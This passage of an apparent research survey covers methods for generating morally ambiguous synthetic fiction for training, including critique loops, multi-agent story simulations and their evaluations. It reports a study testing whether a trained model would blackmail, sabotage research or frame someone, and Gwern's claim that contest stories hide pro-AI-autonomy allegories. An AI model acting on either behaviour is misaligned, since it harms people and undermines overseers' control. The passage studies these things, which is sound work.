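Viewpoint conditioning keeps an event fixed and has several of the people involved tell it. A developer first writes down what happened, then lists what each person saw, believes and wants. The generator writes each account from that person's list alone, so that no narrator knows too much. In the night nurse story, Emily, the doctor on the next shift, the old man and a waiting patient's daughter might give these accounts:

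> I wrote 82 over 50. The last man we sent out in January came back without his toes, and every line of his chart was true.
>
> The pressure was low, so I gave him fluids. By noon he was struggling to breathe. With that chart in front of me I would do it again, and I don't know what to do with that.
>
> They talk over you when your eyes are shut. I've a sister in Hull with a spare room. We haven't spoken since the funeral, but I'd have rung her if they had put me out.
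>
> Mum was on a trolley in the corridor for eleven hours. A nurse brought her a blanket and was very kind. She said there wasn't a bed.

Emily has a good reason for lying, and the doctor's account shows the harm her lie did. The lie may have been unnecessary, given the sister in Hull, but Emily couldn't have known about her. A reader of all four accounts can reasonably judge Emily in more than one way, even if no narrator is subtle.

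Much of this depends on keeping the four accounts together. If a developer splits them into separate training examples, each may be a fairly simple story with an obvious victim or hero. The method also adds fewer plots than texts, since 10,000 accounts of 2,500 events contain at most 2,500 plots.

The GPT-4o characters agreed about nearly every norm, so without further instructions a generator could also have Emily, the doctor and the daughter all conclude that honesty matters most. The prompt probably has to give each of them something to lose. Changing the grammatical person is unlikely to be enough. When *Too Good to be Bad* compared first-person and third-person instructions for playing a character, average scores differed by at most 0.06 points, although that experiment measured how faithfully models played a role. A direct test of viewpoint conditioning would compare readers' judgements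 of Emily after four accounts by different people with their judgements after four accounts by the same narrator.

### Villains and flawed heroes

Several viewpoints help only if the generator can write selfish or dishonest people. The same study had 18 model versions play 800 characters from existing fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. Each prompt described the character's personality and the scene, and told the model to perform as an expert actor. An LLM judge deducted points for out-of-character behaviour.

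| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragon | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoist | 2.71 |
| Villain | 2.62 |

Models played flawed but good people almost as well as paragons. Model-written fiction therefore probably has few morally ambivalent protagonists because models don't write them by default, more than because they can't, and a prompt that asks for a flawed hero has a fair chance of getting one. Models did much worse with characters who put themselves first. A nurse who reports Emily because she wants Emily's job, and hides this from the reader, is one of these harder characters.

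Models can also fail at playing villains by making them openly aggressive rather than softening them. In one scene, two fantasy rulers who are both expert schemers try to outmanoeuvre each other. Claude Opus 4.1 turned this into a shouting match with insults and threats, while GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, kept it a battle of wits. Open aggression is morally simpler than polite deceit, though it may seem darker, because the reader can see at once who is behaving badly. Letting models reason before they answered didn't help. A model's general popularity was also a poor guide to how well it played villains, as GLM-4.6 ranked only tenth on a leaderboard for ordinary chat.

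*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in five open models given profiles of around 600 words. Rewriting a moral character's profile to make the same person immoral lowered two models' scores by about 20 points in scenes with several characters. Changing only the motives field, or the goals and morals within it, had roughly half the effect. Detailed persona prompts did not overcome the problem in either study. A stance in the prompt can evidently change what a character says it believes, but making the character act on it through a whole scene is harder.

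Jun and colleagues also compared a model before and after preference tuning. Its score for staying true to immoral characters fell from 13.4 to 7.0, while its score for moral characters rose slightly, from 15.9 to 16.7. This is more direct evidence than the villain study that assistant training causes the difficulty. As a remedy, Jun and colleagues changed how the model chooses each token, giving more weight to the parts of the profile that it tends to suppress. This narrowed the gap considerably without making the portrayal of moral characters worse. The method requires no further training, but the developer must be able to adjust the generator's token probabilities, which in practice probably means using an open model.

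## Critique and revision

In critique and revision, a model writes a story, a critic compares it with written criteria and lists its faults, and a reviser rewrites the story to remove them. The critic and the reviser may be separate models or the original model with new instructions. The method requires only prompting, so it is available even to developers who cannot adjust a model's token probabilities, as most cannot.

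### The loop and when to stop it

Write s₀ for the first draft, K for the criteria, C for the critic and R for the reviser. Each round then gives

sₜ₊₁ = R(sₜ, C(sₜ, K))

In *Self-Refine* (2023), Madaan and colleagues had one model write an output, comment on it and rewrite it, without further training. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise and revise its answers against written principles, then trained it on the revised answers.

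The revision loop needs a stopping rule. The simplest is a maximum number of rounds, such as the three that Pham and colleagues allowed for repairing stories assembled from fragments of human writing. A developer can also stop when a judge's score no longer rises, or when the critic has no complaints left, but a model told to look for faults will nearly always find some. A contributor to The Motte, a discussion forum, found models very good at editing, from typos to broad changes, but reported that when repeatedly asked to "do it better" they kept returning to a few problems. Trying to script the process more tightly, the contributor ended up with a thirty-page checklist for the model to review over and over.

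Long loops can also reduce variety. Suppose that each round moves every story a fraction a of the way towards the version the critic likes best. The distance between any two stories then shrinks by the same fraction, and after T rounds the share that remains is

(1 − a)ᵀ

With a = 0.2 and three rounds, that is about half. Real revision is less regular, but this calculation shows how a critic's mild preference can add up. Giving each story different criteria would help, because the critic would then pull the stories in different directions.

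### Better sentences, same plot

Some revisions change the wording of a story and others change what happens in it. In the flat version of the night nurse story, a reviser can replace Sarah's tightening chest with "she was frightened" and leave every other line alone. Taking away the hostel place requires more changes, because the supervisor can no longer settle everything with a phone call, the sunrise no longer marks a happy outcome, and somebody has to decide what happens to the old man.

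*Machining Friction* illustrates how little rewording may achieve. Its author took a line that an OpenAI model had written for a fictional AI, "I am nothing if not a democracy of ghosts", and got eleven alternatives from ChatGPT, including "a congress of whispers", any of which would have worked. The author argues that the characters and plot turns in such fiction are just as easy to swap, and that this may be what makes it slop. Replacing one of these lines with another during revision leaves the story just as replaceable.

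In *Can AI Writing Be Salvaged?* (2025), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu hired professional writers to edit about a thousand model-written paragraphs and sorted the faults into seven kinds: cliché, needless exposition, purple prose, poor sentence structure, lack of specific detail, awkward word choice and inconsistent tense. In their method, a model looks for passages with these faults and rewrites only those, using the professionals' edits as examples. Expert readers liked paragraphs edited by other experts best, but tended to prefer the automatic edits to the original text.

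Russell and colleagues applied the method to 278 of the Gemini stories in StoryScope. Gemini did the editing, with 25 examples from professional writers in its prompt. Removing the clichés left the stories almost as recognisable as before to the classifier that uses only narrative features, whose score fell from 95.5 to 93.9 per cent.

One would expect this from fixing most of the seven faults, since better word choice doesn't add a subplot. Needless exposition is different because it should include lines where the narrator states a lesson, such as that kindness and truth were never opposed, and stated lessons are among the features that distinguish model-written stories. Perhaps Gemini left such lines in, or perhaps it cut them and the classifier still identified the stories from other features. The overall score can't distinguish these cases, but comparing the answers to StoryScope's question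 about whether the narrator comments on the theme, before and after editing, would.

The score also doesn't measure whether the stories got better. A reader might enjoy the edited versions much more, even though a classifier still recognises their plots. This kind of editing may help a developer who wants cleaner prose, but it can't be relied on to add mixed motives or unresolved endings.

Russell and colleagues infer that changing a story's narrative choices would take a structural rewrite, which they did not try. A critic could tell the reviser to open with the confession, remove the hostel place and reveal the sicker patient only on the last page. That might bring the story much closer to human fiction, or it might replace one set of model habits with another. To find out, a researcher could keep the 278 stories, the editor and the classifier, and change only the instruction. Readers would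 still have to judge whether the new plots were more ambiguous, because a story can jump around in time and still have a simple moral.

Criticising an outline before the generator writes any prose may take less work than criticising a finished story. A 300-word outline is easier to rearrange than a 5,000-word story, and there are no finished scenes to preserve. The generator might still drift from the improved outline in later chapters, as happened with the one that Zierstek and colleagues trained.

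### A rewrite with a large effect

The clearest measurement of how rewriting affects training data comes from advice rather than fiction. Kutasov and colleagues built a set of chats in which a user has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a rule or evading oversight. Claude drafted each user's request from a section of Anthropic's constitution, improved it, and answered it under extra instructions to follow the constitution. It then reviewed the whole conversation against the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

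The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on versions of this dataset and tested it in invented situations where an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. With the full pipeline, the trained model misbehaved in about 1 per cent of tests. Without the step that improves the request, the rate was 2 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. Without the final rewrite, it was 19 per cent, not far below the 22 per cent before this training.

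That effect is strikingly large, given that the same model wrote and revised the answers and had already been instructed to follow the constitution when it wrote them. Rereading the answers with the text of the principles supplied evidently made an important difference. Kutasov and colleagues think newer models might manage both steps at once, so the effect could be smaller today.

The same step would probably damage a story that is meant to stay unresolved. Suppose Emily had asked Claude for advice before she touched the chart. A good answer would take her worry about the old man seriously, tell her not to falsify the reading, and suggest that she ask the supervisor about a hostel. This is sound advice, but it is also the plot of the flat version. An adviser should look for a solution that leaves nobody worse off, while a writer who wants a dilemma has to rule that solution out. A reviser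 working from a passage on honesty would notice that Emily's lie goes uncorrected, and the obvious correction is to add a scene in which she regrets it.

The ablation covers only the chats, so this is a prediction. It also depends on what guidance the reviser is given. A developer could replace the section on honesty with a page on moral ambiguity, which might require that someone loses something whichever choice is made and that the narrator doesn't say who was right. The rewrite might then have an equally strong effect in the opposite direction. But checking advice against a principle is easier than checking whether thoughtful readers would disagree about a nurse, and a critic that can't do the latter will judge by what it can recognise.

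### How well the critics judge stories

Two studies measured how often automatic judges agree with people about which story is better. *STORYALIGN* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,133 sets of four stories on the same premise, each with one preferred story. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used 500 pairs and had professional screenwriters pick the better story. Both studies also trained their own judges.

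| Judge | Finding the preferred story among four (Xia and colleagues) | Finding the better of two (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 66.3% | – |
| Grok 3 | 62.4% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.8% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 62.0% |
| The group's own best judge | 75.0% | 68.3% |

These general-purpose models are now at least a generation old, and newer ones may do better. But 60 or 62 per cent is not much better than chance. If half of 1,000 rewrites improve their stories and half make them worse, a judge that is right 62 per cent of the time will keep about 310 of the improvements and 190 of the harmful rewrites.

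Specialised reward models did worse than the chat models. Xia and colleagues tested eight existing ones, and four scored below 25 per cent. One of the four was WQRM, which Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu had built from edits to judge writing quality. Its score of 24 per cent suggests that the ability to judge edited passages doesn't carry over to whole stories.

The figures from Xia and colleagues probably overstate somewhat how well the chat models judge stories. Four other language models first ranked most of the stories, and people then checked the rankings, making their own only where those models strongly disagreed. A judge could therefore score well partly by ranking stories as other models do. The screenwriters' choices are a cleaner test, though how close 68 per cent is to the best possible score depends on how often screenwriters agree with one another.

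Li and colleagues also found that a model judge can be unreliable. They showed Gemini 2.5 Pro more than 4,000 pairs from the screenwriters, each in both orders, and kept the pairs on which it agreed with the screenwriters' choice both times. About 1,400 pairs remained, roughly a third, compared with the quarter expected from random guessing.

Their own judge writes an analysis of both stories before it gives its verdict, so it could serve as a critic in a revision loop as well as a scorer. They trained one generator with this judge as the reward and another in the same way with a weaker judge. Human readers preferred the first generator's stories in 62.7 per cent of comparisons. Better critics seem to lead to better stories, at least by the standards of the people whose choices trained the critics.

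Those standards matter more than the error rate, because a consistent taste pulls every story in the same direction, whereas random mistakes would not. In the tests by Xia and colleagues, GPT-4o was right 73 per cent of the time when the preferred story stood out mainly for its fluency, compared with 64 per cent for creativity and 63 for coherence. Existing judges also did markedly worse when the preferred story was written by a human and its rivals by models. In a revision loop, a critic like this would tend to approve the smooth, model-like prose that a first draft already has.

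Training a special judge replaces these tastes with other people's. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their judge reflects its annotators' preferences. Xia and colleagues took some of their training pairs from readership figures on the Chinese site Douban, so their judge partly learned to predict popularity. They made another 30,000 pairs by having a model rewrite a human story, sometimes changing only the ending, and counting the original as better. Such pairs could train a judge to detect endings that a model has made worse. But the prompts asked for deliberate flaws, so the judge may have learned to detect endings that contradict the plot and may miss tidy endings, which usually fit it.

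Neither group asked whether a story supports more than one moral judgement. Xia and colleagues scored coherence, creativity, characterisation, fluency and relevance, and the screenwriters compared qualities including coherence, consistent characters and dramatic impact. A morally open story could do well on all of these, but none of them would stop a reviser from removing that openness to raise the score.

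### The Unslop contest

Unslop, the Hyperstition project's 2026 contest for better AI fiction, left all the writing and revising to models. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results* quotes the rules, which required each entry to be a story of 500 to 10,000 words, with no human prose and no editing after generation, and required entrants to submit their whole setup. *Machining Friction* quotes the organisers' message to semi-finalists, which ruled out human editing specifically and asked for new kinds of prompt harness (a program that runs a model through a series of prompts). Entrants could therefore use a critic and a reviser, provided that both were models.

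Applicants first had to explain what was wrong with AI fiction and how they would fix it. Two rounds of cuts followed, and the first removed a hundred people. The organisers bought each semi-finalist a Claude subscription, or access to another model on request, and set a deadline of 30 April. The *‘Unslop AI fiction contest’ directory* on the essayist Gwern Branwen's website contains work by six finalists. One finalist wrote on The Motte that each finalist's prize was $500 and the top prize was $10,000.

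Entrants relied on more than revision. D. Bohdan, a finalist, built a harness that took human input only at the start, then generated ideas, ranked them and picked one before moving to the next stage. Another finalist, self_made_human, went through dozens of versions of a harness and thought that giving the model a large sample of the finalist's own writing was decisive. The contest had no control group, so the contribution of any one step is unknown.

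The winning story, "The June", is about a man who can turn his experiences into food. The worse the experience, the better the dish, and he leaves his wife in order to cook the best one of all. The premise is promising for a morally ambivalent protagonist, but readers mostly complained about the sentences. One Motte contributor found some of the finalists' ideas interesting but their prose no better than a model's ordinary output. Another also disliked the plots, and cited a passage that uses three metaphors to describe a taste of nothing much. *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest*, in The Common Reader, gave a milder first impression, that the work was not slop but not especially good, and noted that ChatGPT rated it very highly. Gwern did not regret reading the best entries and thought careful editing could make them worth rereading.

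Some of these readers expected an editing pass or two to help. The rules already allowed models unlimited passes, so the entries presumably needed an editor with different taste.

In an essay on the results, Gwern also argues that a large fraction of the stories work as allegories about chatbots, usually about how powerless AIs are and why they deserve more autonomy. Most of the judges noticed no such allegories while reading the semi-finalists. Gwern calls this "AI allegory steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking text.

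The main example in the Hacker News discussion is "The Tallyman", in which a supernatural debt collector has to take exactly what it is owed. One reader found no allegory in it, suspected that the obsession was Gwern's, and said that Senator McCarthy could have found communism in half the stories just as easily. Another agreed that the Tallyman resembles an AI, a mechanical mind that people have awakened, but saw no moral about autonomy. As far as this reader could tell, the creature's rules are its own, and nothing in the story suggests that it would be better without them.

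A reply that appears to be Gwern's notes that the story compares the Tallyman's manner to a clerk's "may I help you", and that the heroine gets her way by arguing from the creature's rules, much as people talk chatbots out of theirs. On this reading, the moral lies in the Tallyman's brief regret. It would like to show mercy but can't, and the characters prepare better defences instead of asking whether it should have some discretion. The reply concedes that another story might have made an easier example.

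The resemblance to a chatbot is fairly convincing, but the case for a message about autonomy is weaker. Spirits that must keep to the letter of a bargain are much older than language models, and a careful reader could interpret many of them as chatbots. The contest may also have encouraged the theme, because it came from a project about AI fiction and *Machining Friction* describes a plan to fill one harness with research on AI. Gwern finds the same allegory in two stories from outside the contest, published in the documentation of Anthropic's Mythos model, but that is a small sample. A fairer test would mix the entries with human stories in the same genres, hide who wrote what, and have readers say what each story is about.

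Gwern, quoted in The Common Reader, also suggests a mechanism. The prompts produced stories as different as urban horror and martial arts comedy, but small biases may have steered them towards the models' usual themes over many tokens and iterations. If so, a story can drift further with each round of revision. A critic from the same family of models would probably not flag the drift, and a developer who used that critic to filter the stories would pass the theme on to the trained model.

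### Two instructions for the night nurse

Much therefore depends on what the critic has to look for. Suppose the draft of the nurse story contains this:

> Emily had written 82 over 50. "He had nowhere to go," she said. Sarah looked at the chart for a long time. Then she went to find the supervisor.

A critic with the instruction "make the lesson clear" will find plenty to do, since these lines have no lesson. The reviser might produce:

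> "He had nowhere to go," Emily said, and Sarah saw that she had meant well. But a chart is a promise to everyone who reads it. She went to find the supervisor, knowing that one day Emily would understand.

The events are the same, but the narrator has taken Sarah's side. Another round could easily have Emily understand straight away.

If the instruction is "strengthen the case for the other side", the critic first has to work out which side the draft favours. Here it is Sarah's, because she acts and nobody answers her. The reviser might write:

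> "He had nowhere to go," Emily said. "I asked you on Tuesday. You said you'd ring round the hostels." Sarah had forgotten. She looked at the chart for a long time. Then she went to find the supervisor.

Now Sarah is partly responsible for the lie she is about to report, and a reader may wonder whether she will mention Tuesday. The instruction should ask for this kind of revision, which adds one fact and no opinions, because otherwise the reviser may just give Emily a longer speech.

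The instruction also refers to a different side from round to round. Once Emily's case is strong, the other side is Sarah's, and the next revision might show the doctor treating the old man for a condition he doesn't have. Two or three rounds are probably enough, since many more would offset every fact and leave every story in the collection evenly balanced. The critic should leave a draft alone if there is no respectable other side, as when Emily is poisoning her patients.

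A sensible stopping rule would use verdicts instead of scores. After each round, several readers say whether Sarah was right and name the event that decided it for them, and the loop ends when they disagree for reasons found in the story. Language models could do most of this reading, but they may share a default answer, so people would need to check a sample. The check for disagreement should come after any general polish for clarity or good values, because the reviser may well put the lesson back during that polish.

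## Drafting by several agents

Some developers divide the work among several agents before there is a draft to critique and revise. Each agent is a language model with its own instructions and its own view of the story so far, and a program calls it when its turn comes. The agents often all run on the same underlying model.

Systems that draft stories with several agents have two main designs. Under a division of labour, each agent has a job, such as planning, writing or editing. In a simulation, most of the agents play characters, who have separate goals and know different things. The characters act, and a narrator writes up the result. Narrative theorists distinguish the events of a story (the fabula) from the way a text presents them (the discourse). According to *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, this split is the most consistent pattern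 among these systems, with one component producing the events and another the prose.

Agents' Room (Huot and colleagues, 2024) is an early system that divides story writing among agents. An orchestrator calls planning agents and then writing agents to produce stories of 1,000 to 2,000 words. In *CreAgentive*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) rebuilt Agents' Room on DeepSeek-V3 and compared it with the same model given a plain prompt. Five human readers rated Agents' Room higher, by 8.07 to 7.50 out of ten, while an LLM judge rated the plain prompt slightly higher, by 7.84 to 7.75.

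### One time step of a simulation

Ho, Aluru and colleagues (2026), in *From Personas to Plot*, describe a simulation called Magnet. The user supplies an opening goal for the story and a profile of each character, covering personality, relationships, aims and so on. The program then repeats one time step, which adds a paragraph to the story:

1. Each character agent reads its profile, the current goal, the recent paragraphs and the facts about the world that concern its character. It proposes what the character does next. All the character agents run on Gemma 4 31B.
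2. A critic, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sends a proposal back if it is vague, repetitive, implausible, out of character or no help towards the goal. When the critic accepts a proposal, or the permitted revisions run out, it writes down how the action would change the world.
3. The narrator, Claude Opus 4.7, reads all the proposals, chooses those that suit the scene and writes the paragraph.
4. The program records the changes that follow from the chosen actions and ignores the others.

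The record of the world is a set of named facts, and a new value overwrites the old one. In one story, a character called Lucia starts with "holding back evidence" set to true, and it becomes false when she reveals a letter. Write W for the whole record, Wᵢ for the part that concerns character i, pᵢ for that character's profile, g for the goal and s for the recent paragraphs. The proposals and the new paragraph y are then

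aᵢ = Character(pᵢ, g, Wᵢ, s)

y = Narrator(a₁, …, aₙ, g, W, s)

A character can therefore be ignorant of something that the narrator knows.

When a chosen action achieves the goal, Opus writes a new goal and a paragraph leading into it. The program also replaces any goal not achieved within 15 steps, because the characters' actions became repetitive at about that point. After about 40 steps, the goals started to repeat similar storylines, so every 40 steps the program moves the story into a new area, for example from a conflict at work to one in the family.

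### How Magnet compared

Ho and colleagues generated five stories with each system at each length. Two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as editors. They marked faults in the whole story and in randomly chosen sections and sentences, then gave scores out of 100. StoryWriter, one of the rival systems, works from a fixed outline.

| System | Faults, 20 pages | Score, 20 pages | Faults, 100 pages | Score, 100 pages |
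|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt to Opus 4.7 | 208.0 | 76.8 | 200.7 | 71.0 |
| StoryBox | 104.9 | 76.0 | 105.4 | 78.7 |
| StoryWriter | 120.3 | 78.2 | 106.4 | 74.1 |
| Magnet | 84.0 | 82.6 | 86.4 | 79.6 |
| Magnet without the critic | 109.0 | 78.1 | – | – |
| Magnet without changing goals | 119.5 | 78.4 | – | – |
| Magnet without the record of the world | 116.9 | 76.4 | – | – |

Magnet has the best average in every column, and all its leads over the rival systems are statistically significant. The researchers also checked a sample of the faults the models had marked, without knowing which system had written each story, and agreed with 84 per cent of them. This check can't reveal faults the models missed.

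Magnet's advantage disappears when the judges score the story as a whole, for logic, theme and the completion of character arcs. On that scale the single prompt scored 87.1 at 20 pages and Magnet 86.2. At 100 pages StoryBox led with 86.2, followed by the single prompt with 81.5 and Magnet with 80.0. Magnet's lead in the combined score therefore comes from its scores for sections and sentences. The comparison with StoryBox and StoryWriter also doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the model, because GPT-5.4 wrote their prose and Opus wrote Magnet's.

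### StoryBox and CreAgentive

*StoryBox* (Chen, Pan and Li, 2025) has its characters live in a simulated world for about a week, one hour at a time. They follow daily plans, move around and talk. Whenever a character makes a plan, there is a 30 per cent chance that it will do something abnormal, such as dropping its routine or starting a quarrel. A storyteller agent then summarises the events, decides the genre, themes and conflicts of each chapter, and writes about 12,000 words. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini.

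The judges were Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and 78 people from various academic backgrounds, who compared stories in pairs. Both ranked StoryBox first for plot, creativity, characters, language, conflict and overall quality. Its wins over plain GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are not very informative, because those models wrote about 1,000 words and the human judges could see the word counts. Its wins over two systems that expand an outline are better evidence, because those systems ran on the same model as StoryBox and wrote around 10,000 words.

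Longer simulations improved characters and conflict but hardly affected plot, which Chen and colleagues attribute partly to the storyteller's strong guidance. Removing the random abnormal behaviour hurt the stories more than removing either of the other components they tested, and conflict was among the qualities that declined most. This suggests that much of the conflict came from a random number in the program, and that characters pursuing only their own goals tended to get along.

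The sample story that Chen and colleagues published supports this. Time has frozen in a city for everyone except a small group. In the premise, one of them, a troubled teenager named Tommy, sees the freeze as a chance to escape his problems, so he has a reason to want it to last. But in the published excerpts he complains of feeling stuck and helps make an art installation. The main quarrel is over whether to study data or share feelings. Sophia, a police officer, tells the group that both are valid, they combine the two, and the city starts to thaw. GPT-4o mini also wrote the characters' profiles, and Sophia's daily plan included "Mediate conflicts".

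CreAgentive puts more emphasis on what characters don't know. For each chapter, one agent proposes several short-term goals. Character agents then develop a plot for each goal in relay, building on one another's contributions but seeing only the information that concerns their own character. A scorer picks the best plot, two other agents look up relevant past events and planned future ones, and a writer agent writes the chapter. Cheng and colleagues prefer a relay to debate or competition between agents because it "effectively avoids unnecessary conflicts". They probably mean clashes between the agents' contributions, but agents that always build on what came before may also produce characters who seldom oppose each other.

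DeepSeek-R1 gave CreAgentive 8.17 out of ten, and the same five readers, all literature enthusiasts, gave it 8.28. They gave *Worm*, a long human-written web novel, 8.37 and 8.71 respectively.

### Agents, or just more work?

All these systems use much more compute than a single prompt, and they also plan and keep records. To show that the separate agents help, a study has to remove them and keep everything else the same.

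Magnet's ablations remove the critic, the changing goals or the record, but never the character agents. Without the record, the score was 76.4, about the same as for one prompt to Opus, although the editors still marked far fewer faults. Record-keeping may therefore explain much of the benefit, and it doesn't require several agents. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) describes a single agent that writes chapter by chapter while tracking characters, past events and things that must still happen. The quality and consistency of its stories stayed stable from 10,000 words to 100,000.

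CreAgentive comes closer to testing whether the characters' separate views improve the stories. Its score fell from 8.48 to 8.20 without the relay between characters, and to 7.93 without the agents that look up past and future events. Removing the relay also reduces computing time, so even the smaller drop may not be due to the loss of separate views.

*CuriousTogether* (Borah, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) controlled for computing by comparing three agents on the same model, which took turns writing a story, with one agent that criticised and revised its own work using about as many tokens. It reports that the groups did better overall, including on stories. But it measures diversity as the average distance between sentences within one story, so a story that wanders off its subject scores well. Telling the agents to ask each other questions raised this diversity from 0.51 to 0.62. It also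 moved the stories slightly further from the reference stories whose titles served as prompts, though not significantly so after correction for the number of tasks tested.

### Convergence

Li, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Review* that agents that read each other's work may become more alike, and propose blind review as a remedy. Three agents each write a science fiction story of about 300 words, comment on the others' drafts, and revise without seeing how the others have revised. With a small Llama model, the resulting stories were further from a collection of classic science fiction (0.441) than stories from a single prompt (0.345). But agents that openly read each other's drafts and updated their own reached 0.435, so the blindness itself added little. The measure also can't detect whether the new stories resemble one another, because it compares them with old novels. A GPT-4o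 judge scored the treatment of ethical and philosophical themes at 4.00 out of five for blind review and 3.40 for the single prompt, but the agents had three rounds and the single prompt had only one attempt.

The clearest evidence of convergence comes from conversations between models. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds with no set topic. The models' vocabulary kept growing, but the range of meanings stayed narrow, and separate runs drifted toward similar meanings. Human discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and length, had a wider range of meanings. Kong and colleagues tried 13 remedies, including new personas, more agents and a mixture of model families, and none reliably helped.

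Mixing model families made no difference, so sharing a model probably doesn't explain this. A single model that kept reading its own output also settled down in much the same way. Kong and colleagues suspect the feedback itself, since whatever is already common in the conversation makes more of the same likely. The result may not fully apply to stories, because characters have goals and a plot, which these agents lacked, and most stories end long before round 1,000. Still, Magnet's characters had goals and began repeating themselves after 15 steps.

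None of the evaluations of Magnet, StoryBox or CreAgentive measured whether a hundred stories from the same system differ from one another. StoryBox ought to have some advantage in variety. If six characters each plan once a day for a week, they make 42 plans. About 13 of these will be abnormal, and they will almost never fall in the same places in two runs. But the same storyteller would choose the themes and conflicts for both runs, and could easily turn different events into the same plot.

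*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) measured repetition across many stories, but only of characters' names. It found that two characters picked at random from one model's stories had the same name 7.3 per cent of the time. A reviewer agent that looked up each name in a database of earlier stories, and asked for a rewrite if the name was overused, cut this to about 1 per cent. A cheaper procedure with no reviewer cut it to 0.4 per cent. The model left the names blank and suggested five sets, and a program picked a set that earlier stories had rarely used. Both methods work because they keep a tally of names across stories. The three simulations keep records only within a story, so a developer who wanted varied endings would have to add a similar tally of how conflicts end.

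### The night nurse, acted out

There is a plausible argument that simulation should preserve moral conflict. A model that writes the whole nurse story has to speak for everyone, and the easiest way to be fair to them all is to find the old man a hostel place. If Emily, the doctor and the patients are separate agents, none of them has to reconcile the others. Suppose one time step begins like this:

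| Character | Knows | Wants | Proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily | The reading is false | To keep the old man off the street | Throws away the monitor's printout |
| The doctor | The chart reads 82 over 50 | To raise the pressure | Orders fluids |
| The old man | His sister in Hull has a spare room | Not to have to ring her | Pretends to be asleep |
| Sarah | The chart and the monitor disagree | To avoid accusing a friend | Photographs the monitor |

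The doctor is about to harm a patient by doing the job properly, because the program keeps the true reading from the doctor. No agent has to be cruel or even careless for this to happen. This is the best part of the argument, because the separation of knowledge doesn't depend on how the model tends to behave.

Separate goals are harder to maintain. Every character agent in Magnet runs on the same Gemma model, which has presumably learned in post-training that honesty is good. Emily's profile can include an instruction to hide the printout, but models play deceptive people badly even with detailed instructions. Emily may well confess after a step or two, and Sarah, played by the same model, may well forgive her. Using a different model for each character might delay this, though other assistants have had similar training.

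The other agents can also remove the conflict. In Magnet, the critic decides what an action does to the world, so the fluids hurt the old man only if Gemini writes that they do. The critic also rejects actions that don't advance the goal. If the goal is "resolve the problem with the chart", it may reject the old man's pretending to be asleep, and the secret about Hull would be lost too. A goal such as "get through the ward round" would allow more actions of this kind. When proposals would change the world in contradictory ways, the narrator usually keeps only those that fit together. This keeps the story consistent, but if Emily wants to correct the chart while Sarah wants to lock it away as evidence, it may remove the disagreement the scene is about.

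The narrator then writes the only text the trained model will learn from. It can give the doctor doubts, explain Emily's motives or add that kindness and truth were never opposed. It can also invent the hostel place, unless the record rules this out. A developer could enter "no other bed tonight" as a fact, but Magnet lets later updates overwrite facts, so the program would have to lock this one. It would also help to tell the narrator to include at least one action that works against another, without commenting on either.

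No one has yet tested whether simulated stories are more morally ambiguous. StoryBox's judges rated conflict, but the definition they used counts opportunities for "growth, confrontation, and resolution" as a strength. A fair test would give one model all four rows of the table in a single prompt and four agents one row each. Both versions would have the same narrator and the same number of tokens, and readers would judge Emily without knowing which version they had read.

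### What it costs

Reported prices vary widely, depending mainly on the models used. The last column of the table gives the cost of 40,000 stories of 5,000 words each, assuming that cost rises in proportion to length.

| Method | Reported cost | Per 1,000 words | 40,000 stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet | $6 for 10,000 to 15,000 words | 40 to 60 cents | $80,000 to $120,000 |
| CreAgentive on GPT-5-mini | $1.45 for 5,270 words | 28 cents | $55,000 |
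| CreAgentive on DeepSeek-V3 | 15 cents for 634 words | 24 cents | $49,000 |
| CreAgentive on Qwen3-30B | 1.4 cents for 2,506 words | 0.6 cents | $1,150 |
| One prompt per story, as in StoryScope | 8.6 cents for about 5,000 words | 1.7 cents | $3,400 |

The StoryScope figure includes a detailed analysis of every story, so prompting alone costs less. Cheng and colleagues' cheapest version costs $1.44 per hundred chapters by their own detailed figures, although they advertise a price below $1. For StoryBox, Chen and colleagues report running time instead of cost. It takes about four hours to simulate and write up a week in the lives of six characters, so a hundred copies running in parallel would need more than two months to produce 40,000 such stories.

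Magnet is therefore too expensive for most training corpora, unless a developer needs only a few thousand stories or replaces Opus with a cheaper model. A small open model makes the method affordable, though Qwen's stories scored lower than DeepSeek's when both wrote from the same plot. When CreAgentive runs on DeepSeek-V3, working out the plot accounts for 88 per cent of the cost and writing the prose for 12 per cent. So a developer could simulate the night on the ward once and, at little extra cost, have it narrated separately by Emily, the doctor and the daughter of the patient still waiting for a bed.

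## Sampling and selecting for variety

Generating a story from a single prompt costs much less than running a simulation, so a developer can generate far more stories than the training set needs and select which ones to keep. The developer can also change how the generator samples each word, ask for several stories in one request, or show the generator what it has already written. None of these methods changes the generator's weights, and most work through an ordinary commercial interface.

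### Temperature

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score z. The program turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The temperature T enters here:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

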